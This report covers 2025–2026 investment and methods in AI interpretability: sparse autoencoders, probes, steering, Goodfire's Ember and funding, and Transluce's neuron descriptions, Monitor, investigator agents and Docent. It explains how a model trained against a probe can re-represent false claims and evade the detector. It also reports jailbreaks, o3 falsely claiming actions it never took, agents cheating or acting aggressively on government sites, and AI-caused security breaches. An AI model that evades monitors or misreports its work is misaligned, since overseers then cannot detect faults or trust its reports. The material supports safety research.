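# Investment in AI interpretability research in 2025: Goodfire, Transluce, company teams and grants

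## What interpretability research does and what it costs

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network and why the network produces its outputs. Most of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations, roughly as a programmer might recover the logic of a program from its compiled form. Researchers hope to use what they learn to detect deception and to explain and correct particular mistakes. In 2025 investors, grant-makers and AI companies put more money and staff into this work.

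### Why a trained network is hard to read

Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but not the rules the model follows. The procedure adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the network predicts text well, and nobody decides what any one parameter is for. A trained network comes with no list of components. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasts this with a car, whose makers can assess its safety from the specifications of its components.

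Researchers can record a neural network's activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token. These vectors are easy to print, but people can learn almost nothing from reading them, because nearly every number is active on every input and a single number may rise and fall with many unrelated subjects.

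The usual explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers, and the network fits in more concepts than it has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does limited harm because any one passage involves only a few concepts. A pattern of activation that appears to stand for a recognisable concept is called a feature.

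### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. Call the activation vector of one token x. The SAE turns x into a list of feature strengths f, then uses f to build an approximation x′ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Training sets the matrices W_e and W_d and the vectors b_e and b_d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x′ is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training pushes down a loss with two terms:

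loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × penalty(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x′. The second term keeps f sparse, and λ sets its weight. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, an early release from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, the penalty is the total size of the feature strengths. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, instead penalised the number of active features and replaced plain ReLU with a version that has a learned threshold. A penalty on size is known to shrink every strength, including the correct ones.

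Take a toy case in which x has two numbers and the SAE has three features. Let the columns of W_d be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the rows of W_e be the same three directions, and set b_e = (−5, −5, 0) and b_d = (0, 0). For x = (3.2, 4.1):

- W_e x = (3.2, 4.1, 5.2), and adding b_e gives (−1.8, −0.9, 5.2).
- ReLU leaves f = (0, 0, 5.2), so only the third feature is active.
- x′ = 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), with a squared error of 0.01.

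With λ = 0.1 and a penalty on size, the single feature that nearly reproduces x has a loss of 0.01 + 0.52 = 0.53. The first two features, with f = (3.2, 4.1, 0), would reproduce x perfectly but have a higher loss of 0.73. The single feature also has the lower loss under a penalty on the number of active features, at 0.11 against 0.20.

Real SAEs have the same form but are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on a given token.

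This training produces features without labels, so a person or a model has to guess what each one represents from the passages that activate it. Goodfire showed Claude passages that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked what they had in common. The company then checked whether Claude's label was enough to tell passages that activate the feature from distractors.

Such labels can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives false reassurance, since most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves seen features become less specific at weak activations. They answered that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to change the behaviour, but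 it helps less if the feature is supposed to serve as an alarm, because a weak signal may then mean very little.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is likely to be false. It usually computes σ(w · x + b), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as true and false sentences, record the activations and fit w and b. Probes are cheap to train, but researchers must know in advance which property to look for, and the probe may instead detect something that merely accompanies that property in the examples. An SAE needs no labels and can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. However, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still described comprehensive sets of SAEs as costly compared with probes.

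Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. If d is the column of W_d that belongs to the feature, the researcher replaces x with

x + αd

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In the toy case, steering on the third feature with α = 10 moves x from (3.2, 4.1) to (9.2, 12.1). This is the same as raising the feature's strength from 5.2 to 15.2 and adding back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so whatever the SAE missed passes through unchanged.

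When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical use, in which features were used to push Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, towards refusing requests. Experiments like these are better evidence than a plausible label, because they test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour.

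Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. It also found that suppressing a behaviour often took several features, while encouraging it took one. Its researchers suspected that some features are spread over several layers, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer captures only part of each.

Templeton's group also tried to steer the model with directions computed from the same few examples that had led them to a feature. In most cases these directions failed, even where the feature succeeded. The comparison used very little data, and the group drew no general conclusion against probes from it.

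### Where the money goes

Much of the money spent on interpretability research goes to staff. As of April 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of $315,000 to $560,000 a year for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, and Goodfire offered $200,000 to $400,000 for one of its posts. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in May 2024. A team of that size at Anthropic's advertised salaries would cost $5.7 million to $10.1 million a year, before equity and benefits. The job's duties partly explain the pay. They include collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations, and Anthropic calls engineering and infrastructure a bottleneck for its research.

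Researchers need computing power both to run the model under study, which produces activations, and to train the SAE on them. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two small Google models and a few layers of a third, with more than 400 SAEs in its main release. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that this took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Google can afford that much computing, but most university groups cannot. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all the layers of a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with the methods of the time would take much more computing than training the model itself.

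Researchers also need space to store the numbers a model computes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta produces 8,192 numbers per token at one layer. At 2 bytes each, that is about 16 kilobytes per token, or about 16 terabytes for a billion tokens at that layer. Storing all 80 layers would take about 1.3 petabytes.

Storing activations makes sense because researchers train many sparse autoencoders on the same ones. Lieberum's team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Gemma Scope used about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of disk space. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes for the successor, Gemma Scope 2.

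Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes what this work involves on a current large model. The company wanted activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for 3 billion tokens. A naive set-up, which Goodfire puts at 100 tokens a second, would take nearly a year. The company's engineers instead modified SGLang, open-source software for running large models quickly.

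SGLang is fast because it merges texts from different requests into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks, but this makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. The modified version copies the activations into spare GPU memory, moves them to disk in the background so the model never pauses, and then regroups them by original text. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines took about six hours. The compressed result took up about 33 terabytes.

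Six hours on 80 GPUs is 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,440 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is less than two days' pay at the bottom of Anthropic's range. The estimate excludes training the SAE, failed attempts and all the other layers. Still, for a single layer, the main expense seems to be the engineers who can make such a run possible.

Storage may also get cheaper. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the length of SAE training fixed and varied how many different activations they used, repeating a smaller stored set where necessary. Quality rose quickly with the size of the set and then levelled off, so they could store 8 to 64 times fewer activations with negligible loss. The saving was smallest for the SAEs with the most features, because repeating a stored set cannot add rare concepts that are missing from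 it. Their largest SAE had about 128,000 features and their largest models had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a team working on a trillion-parameter model would save.

### Open and closed models

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. A customer who uses a model through a chat window or a paid interface normally gets text but no activations. Outsiders therefore work mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Goodfire needed no special arrangement with Moonshot AI to study Kimi K2 Thinking, or with Meta to train SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It released those SAEs for free in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

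The company that owns a closed model, such as Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, decides who may examine it and what they may publish. Anthropic withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet from its paper, for safety and competitive reasons. Lieberum and colleagues said they released Gemma Scope partly because work on proprietary models is hard for others to build on. Even an outside group that can afford computing and engineers cannot examine the most widely used models without their owners' permission.

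### History: the field at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024 the largest published SAE projects came from three AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic had used SAEs to find interpretable features in a one-layer toy model with 512 neurons, but it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. In May 2024 Anthropic showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. The features found in that model represented people, cities, errors in code and deception, among other things, and many responded to the same concept in several languages.

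OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The researchers kept only the k largest feature strengths for each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August, some months before its researchers began to doubt how useful SAEs were. Goodfire, then a new company, published a demonstration on a small Llama model in September and later released a commercial platform, Ember.

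The SAEs left a great deal out. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7%, but when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI thought a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Researchers also disagreed on how to measure an SAE's quality, so funders had no accepted measure of progress.

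In 2025, funding for interpretability research came from venture capital, with Goodfire as the main example; from grants and donations, which supported non-profits such as Transluce; and from the research budgets of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

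## Venture capital: Goodfire and its Ember platform

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells interpretability tools and runs its own research. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Between August 2024 and February 2026 it raised $207 million in three rounds.

### Founders and funding

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, had built his previous company to more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Dan Balsam, his head of AI there, became Goodfire's chief technology officer. The third founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. The company hired Lee Sharkey, who pioneered the use of SAEs on language models, and Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who is now at Anthropic.

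| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, through the Anthology Fund |
| Series A | 17 April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
| Series B | 5 February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

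Anthropic took part in the Series A but did not lead it. Anthropic and Menlo jointly run the Anthology Fund, which had already backed Goodfire at the seed stage as one of its first investments. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Goodfire was the first company from the fund to reach a full Series A, and the round was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the Series B investors.

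In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a safety reason for investing. He said that understanding of AI systems had to keep pace with their capabilities, and called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Deedy Das, a Menlo partner who joined Goodfire's board, expected AI models to be everywhere and people to refuse to let black boxes govern their lives. He also thought Goodfire had the best team for the problem and was already turning its research into a product.

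Das added that Goodfire was the only lab able to interpret DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that January. The claim comes from an investor in Goodfire, and any group with enough hardware could have tried to interpret R1 because its weights are open.

A $50 million Series A is large for a field whose main expense is people. At the salary of $200,000 to $400,000 a year that Goodfire advertised for one post, it would pay for 125 to 250 researcher-years, before any spending on computing.

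### How Ember worked

Investors could already see Goodfire's product, Ember, which launched on 23 December 2024 as a service for two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire ran the models on its own machines, and customers' programs sent text to them through an API (a programming interface). Unlike an ordinary chatbot API, Ember also let customers read and change the model's internal features.

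For the 70B model, Goodfire trained an SAE at layer 50 of 80, with about 121 features active on each token. Ember gave customers two ways to search for the features they cared about.

In a feature search, the customer typed a word such as "conciseness" and got back features with matching labels. The results depended on the accuracy of the labels, which a language model had written. In a contrastive search, the customer supplied two sets of example conversations, such as one with curt replies and one with chatty ones, and Ember searched for features that distinguished them. This method relied less on labels, but if the chatty examples also happened to be about cooking, a cooking feature could rank near the top.

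Once customers found a feature, they could use it to steer the model. Choosing the right features and strengths by hand was hard in a model this large, so Goodfire added Auto Steer, which proposed both from a short description of the desired behaviour.

Customers could also make steering conditional. Goodfire's main example was a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In simplified form the rule is:

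if f_jailbreak > t, replace x with x + αd_refusal

Here f_jailbreak is the strength of a feature that responds to jailbreak attempts, t is a threshold, and d_refusal is the direction of a feature that makes the model refuse. On an ordinary request, f_jailbreak stays below t and nothing changes. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection for testing jailbreaks, and reported a drastic gain in robustness with no loss of performance or speed and no added cost.

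A low threshold t catches more attacks but makes the model refuse more harmless requests, so a test of the defence needs to count both. The rule also does nothing against a new kind of jailbreak that doesn't activate the feature.

Ember's features could also be used as inputs to a classifier. Goodfire built one for the sentiment of financial news from three features of the 8B model, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The classifier was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about how strong each feature is, and it was right 75% of the time with little tuning. Anyone can follow how it reaches an answer, which is rarely possible with a fine-tuned language model. Whether 75% is good depends on how often always guessing the most common sentiment would be right. Goodfire claimed only that such classifiers "may" be faster and cheaper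 than the alternatives.

### What steering costs

Goodfire also found that steering could harm the model's factual accuracy. The geometry of features suggests one likely reason. Feature directions overlap, so pushing the activations along one direction also moves them along others. If d and e are the directions of two features, each of length 1, adding αd to the activations changes their component along e by

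α(d · e)

If the overlap d · e is only 0.05, steering with α = 10 changes the component along e by 0.5. That change may not matter by itself, but a model has many features, and steering shifts every one that overlaps with d, including some that the model uses to recall facts. Conditional steering limits the damage to cases that trigger the rule. A customer who wants a permanent change of tone doesn't get this protection and may have to accept a less accurate model.

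This is a serious drawback for a commercial product, because a customer can often change the tone by asking for it in the prompt. Steering has to do something that prompting cannot, or do the same things more reliably.

### From a public service to selected customers

Two of Goodfire's early partnerships used features to study a model without changing its behaviour. One was with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, which had trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA sequences. Developers of such a model need interpretability more than chatbot developers do, because they can't ask the model in words what it has learned. Goodfire published an interpretation of Evo 2 in February 2025 and a second study, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, that August. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, said Goodfire's tools had let his team extract novel biological concepts from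 the model.

In October 2025 Goodfire described a system it had put into production at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal data such as names and addresses in text. The system used SAE probes, which are classifiers that take feature strengths as input instead of raw activations. This is a modest use of interpretability, but it has a clear measure of success and a paying customer.

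Goodfire launched Ember to make large-scale interpretability accessible to the wider research community. By February 2026, the company had closed the public API and demo. Researchers could still download the SAEs Goodfire had released for free, but had to run the models themselves. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

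Goodfire had meanwhile turned to a small number of larger customers. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its Series B announcement, described a "model design environment" for examining models and training data, changing a model's behaviour and monitoring it in use. Goodfire's researchers worked in this environment with customers, and the company was taking on only "a few select design partners". It launched a new product, Silico, in April 2026, and in May announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, a data security audit that corporate buyers often ask for. The change makes commercial sense, but outside researchers lost a cheap way to experiment on a large model.

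### The results behind the Series B

Goodfire led its Series B announcement with two results. The first was that it had halved hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, in a language model. It did this with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more like those that score well. Goodfire used interpretability to detect the hallucinations and target the training at them.

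The figure of one half comes from the company, and the announcement does not define what the company counted. A model can make fewer false statements by making fewer statements overall. Training that removed half of the false claims and a third of the true ones would be much less valuable than training that removed only false ones. A fair comparison would report the reductions in both false and true claims, along with the results of ordinary training on the same examples without interpretability.

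The second result came from a model that Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks on DNA that affect how cells use their genes. Goodfire said it had identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by reverse-engineering this model. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

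Both the finding and its rank are again Goodfire's claims, and the announcement does not include the number of patients or any error rates. Biomarkers need testing on patients from other clinics, since a model may be relying on age or on differences in how laboratories handled the samples. Interpretability can help because a biologist who knows which signal a model uses can test that signal directly.

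In an earlier study, McGrath and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to a grandmaster. Goodfire regards this as the first proof that people can learn from a model in this way. Chess was an easier case than medicine because a player can check a new idea by playing it out.

### Intentional design and the objection to it

The work on hallucinations is part of a larger programme that Goodfire calls intentional design, which uses interpretability to guide what a model learns during training. McGrath made the case for it in an essay that Goodfire published on the day of the Series B. In control theory, an open-loop system, such as a toaster on a timer, runs without checking its results, while a closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, measures its results and corrects itself. McGrath thinks training today is mostly open-loop,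 because developers choose the data, start the run and watch a few summary numbers. Amodei had compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop, and McGrath replied that people can't properly steer it either.

To close the loop, developers need a detector that reads the model's internals during training and feeds the result back. With a probe as the detector, the score for an answer could take the form

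score = quality − λ × σ(w · a + b)

where a is the model's activation vector, σ(w · a + b) is the probe's estimate that the answer contains a false claim, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Many safety researchers distrust this idea, because the model can raise its score either by no longer making false claims or by representing them differently, so that the probe no longer detects them. For example, a probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −3 returns σ(3), or about 0.95, when the model represents a false claim as a = (3, 0). If training moves that representation to (0, 3), the probe returns σ(−3), or about 0.05. The later layers can adapt to the change, so that the model keeps making the same false claims.

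The developers are then worse off than before, because the fault is still there and the probe that would have revealed it has stopped working. They would probably notice if the model still hallucinated, since people can check facts by other means, but they might miss continued deception. Detecting deception is one of the main reasons for funding interpretability.

Balsam and McGrath answered with the slogan "don't fight backprop", which became the title of an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Backprop, short for backpropagation, calculates how each parameter should change to improve the score. They argue that a model learns to evade a detector when the rest of its training still rewards the behaviour that the detector penalises. They recommend instead changing what the training rewards, so that the model gains nothing by evading the detector. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*,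 published in June 2026, follows the same approach by trying to reveal what a dataset will teach a model before training begins.

This answers part of the objection. It works best when developers know which examples cause the problem and can change them. It helps less with a behaviour like deception, which may be useful across many different tasks.

Developers can also make evasion harder by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's answers. Training cannot change the frozen copy's activations, so the evasion in the example above no longer works, although the new model might still learn to phrase false claims in ways the probe misses. A second detector that is never used in training would show whether this had happened. None of these measures proves that a model has not learned to hide something, and the case for intentional design will depend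 on tests of whether it has.

### Cammarata's essay

The company's next big public argument was Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. In the 26,000-word essay, which he labelled a working hypothesis, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, the assumption behind SAEs. Many neurons, the individual units inside a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things, and researchers took this as a sign of superposition and a reason to use SAEs. Cammarata now thinks most neurons make sense as they are.

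His strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that he had studied at OpenAI. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable. He retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions became less specific, so that a single neuron covered many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated concepts as they should have under superposition.

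The evidence on language models is more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling these its poles. They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

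Cammarata explains much of the apparent mess as gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its functions were unrelated. He concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation is included. Critics had raised the same problem about SAE features.

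*Media Monitor* (2026) summarised several objections collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

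That last question probably matters most, since a model's neurons may each be legible and still be too many at once for anyone to follow. Curt Tigges, also of Goodfire, and his co-authors tested this in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

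inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Neither result contradicts Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons mean. They do suggest that explaining a single prediction gets harder as models grow, even if every neuron is clear.

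SAEs could still be useful even if neurons are legible. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next, because the need to save space is greater there. She doesn't expect it in the neurons inside each layer, because the interference would cause too much noise. Ember's SAEs read the residual stream, so if she is right, Goodfire's first product addressed a real problem even if Cammarata is correct about neurons.

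### OpenAI's interest in buying the company

On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

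The reported price was more than four times the valuation that investors had agreed to in February. It is weaker evidence of Goodfire's worth than a completed funding round, because OpenAI only explored the purchase. Still, OpenAI's interest suggests that a leading AI company saw interpretability as a possible solution to an urgent problem of its own. A sale would also have given OpenAI control of a company in which its rival Anthropic had invested. On the day of the report, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine OpenAI's models from inside the company.

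## Grants and donations: Transluce and the funding programmes

Transluce, another of the four groups in OpenAI's programme, is a non-profit research lab in San Francisco that depends mainly on donations. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, an interpretability researcher from MIT, launched it on 23 October 2024. It builds tools that use AI to examine other AI systems.

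### Why a non-profit, and who pays for it

In their launch letter, Transluce's founders argued that companies building AI cannot be the main judges of its safety, because they also have commercial priorities. The founders wanted tools that anyone could inspect and criticise, and planned to test them in public on open-weight models before taking them to AI companies and governments. But one reader of the letter pointed out that developers can tune a model to any public test, whereas an evaluator who runs the test as a service knows how many attempts the developers made.

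Transluce's first tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. In those seven months the lab took in $6.9 million, nearly all of it in donations, and spent $1.7 million. It had seven employees. Pay and benefits made up 47% of spending and information technology 28%. The public copy omits the donors' names.

In December 2025 Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% on evaluating new models and risks of public concern. Governance work and new research topics would get 10% each, and overheads 5%. Earned revenue made up about a fifth of its funding at the time. The target was less than a tenth of the $150 million that Goodfire raised two months later.

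Some of the donors work for the companies whose models Transluce evaluates. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal gifts. None came from AI developers as organisations, and by November 2026 the lab had carried out no paid evaluations. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. These rules deal with direct pressure, but Transluce still depends on these donors, since a lab that gets about a third of its income from one company's staff would struggle to replace that money.

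### Describing neurons

Two of the tools that Transluce released at its launch worked on model internals. The first produced written descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the Meta models that Goodfire also used. This model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all, far too many for people to label by hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and keep the passages that activate each neuron most strongly.
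2. Show these passages to a language model, with the activations marked, and ask for several possible descriptions of the neuron.
3. Give each description to a second model, the simulator, which has to predict from the description alone how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations and keep the description with the highest correlation.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "She paid rupees in Mumbai" are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). Given the description "currencies", the simulator might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real values. Given "Indian cities", it might predict (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), which has a correlation of 0. The first description scores higher, although it misses the neuron's weak response to "Mumbai".

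OpenAI had used the same basic method in 2023, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. Transluce trained small open models to write them, which made it affordable to describe every neuron. Transluce considers its descriptions the best available, and users had downloaded them more than 12,000 times by late 2025.

### Monitor and the 9.11 mistake

Transluce's second tool, Monitor, uses these descriptions. A user types a prompt, and Monitor lists the neurons that were most active or that had the most influence on a chosen word of the answer. It groups neurons with related descriptions, and the user can suppress a group and run the prompt again.

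In the best-known example, Llama said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, a mistake that many language models used to make. Monitor showed that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses were active. The model may have treated the numbers as dates or verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce's researchers suppressed such neurons, the model gave the right answer.

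A Monitor user reported a similar case in a comment on the launch letter. Llama gave zero as the number of r's in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model gave the correct count, two.

A corrected answer is weak evidence for the explanation, though these cases are appealing because anyone can follow them. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 has only two possible answers, so any disturbance large enough to change the model's answer will correct it. The "berry" case is a little stronger, since the model could have switched to another wrong number. A proper test would use many questions, including some the model already answers correctly, and would suppress an equal number of unrelated neurons for comparison.

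### Investigator agents

The third tool released at the launch searches for odd behaviour in a model without examining its internals. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and a language model called an investigator writes prompts that might provoke it. The target model replies, another model scores the reply, and reinforcement learning trains the investigator to write prompts that get higher-scoring replies.

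This training fails when the behaviour is rare. If a prompt provokes it once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies will contain no example 99% of the time, so the investigator gets no signal that its prompts are improving. In June 2025 Transluce published a way around this called the propensity bound (PRBO). A helper model writes replies that show the behaviour, and the method then calculates how likely the target model would have been to write them itself.

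Let p(y|x) be the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x, let q(y|x) be the same probability for the helper, and let r(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well y matches the description. The investigator is rewarded with the right-hand side of

log Σ p(y|x) r(y) ≥ average of [log p(y|x) + log r(y) − log q(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible replies and the average is over replies that the helper writes. The left-hand side measures how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour, so the reward can never overstate it.

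In the simplest case, the helper always writes the same bad reply, with r = 1 and q = 1, and the reward is log p. A prompt that raises p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 then increases the reward by 2.3, even though 100 ordinary replies to it would usually still not include the bad one. The investigator also has to keep its prompts realistic, because a strange enough prompt can make a model write almost anything.

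Transluce used this method to find that some open-weight models tended to recommend self-harm to users. PRBO needs the target's probabilities, which outsiders can compute for open-weight models but often can't get for closed ones. Investigators that rely only on the target's replies have also worked on closed models. In September 2025 Transluce reported that small specialised models could find jailbreaks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every leading system it tested.

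### From model internals to oversight

Transluce got its best-known result of 2025 by reading and testing what a model wrote, without examining its internals. OpenAI gave the lab early access to o3, a reasoning model, and on the day OpenAI released it in April, Transluce reported that o3 often falsely claimed to have taken actions for the user, such as running code.

Reading transcripts by hand takes a long time, particularly for agents, which may take hundreds of steps on one task. Transluce built Docent to speed this up. A researcher uploads a set of transcripts and asks a question in plain language, such as where the agent cheated. A language model reads every transcript, picks out passages that seem to answer the question and groups similar ones. The researcher then checks the passages against the original text. By late 2025 more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic,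 Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR. Anthropic used it in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before release.

Docent has probably had more practical influence than Monitor because it works on any model whose transcripts are available. Users can also check its answers by reading the relevant passage in the transcript, which is much easier than checking a claim about what a neuron represents.

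Transluce's *Research*, a dated list of its publications, shows how the lab's interests widened:

- **October 2024:** neuron descriptions, Monitor and the first investigator agents.
- **April to September 2025:** the o3 test, the search for rare behaviours and the work on jailbreaks.
- **November and December 2025:** four reports on model internals, including one on how models represent their users.
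- **July and August 2026:** plans for "foundation models for oversight", meaning AI models trained specifically to examine other models, and an evaluation of how chatbots handle mental health.
- **September and October 2026:** investigations of AI agents on the public internet, some of which had used aggressive techniques on US and Canadian government websites.

The lab also began working on governance. In October 2025 it hired Conrad Stosz, who had led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It founded the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. That December the forum published AEF-1, a standard for the access, transparency and independence that an outside evaluation needs.

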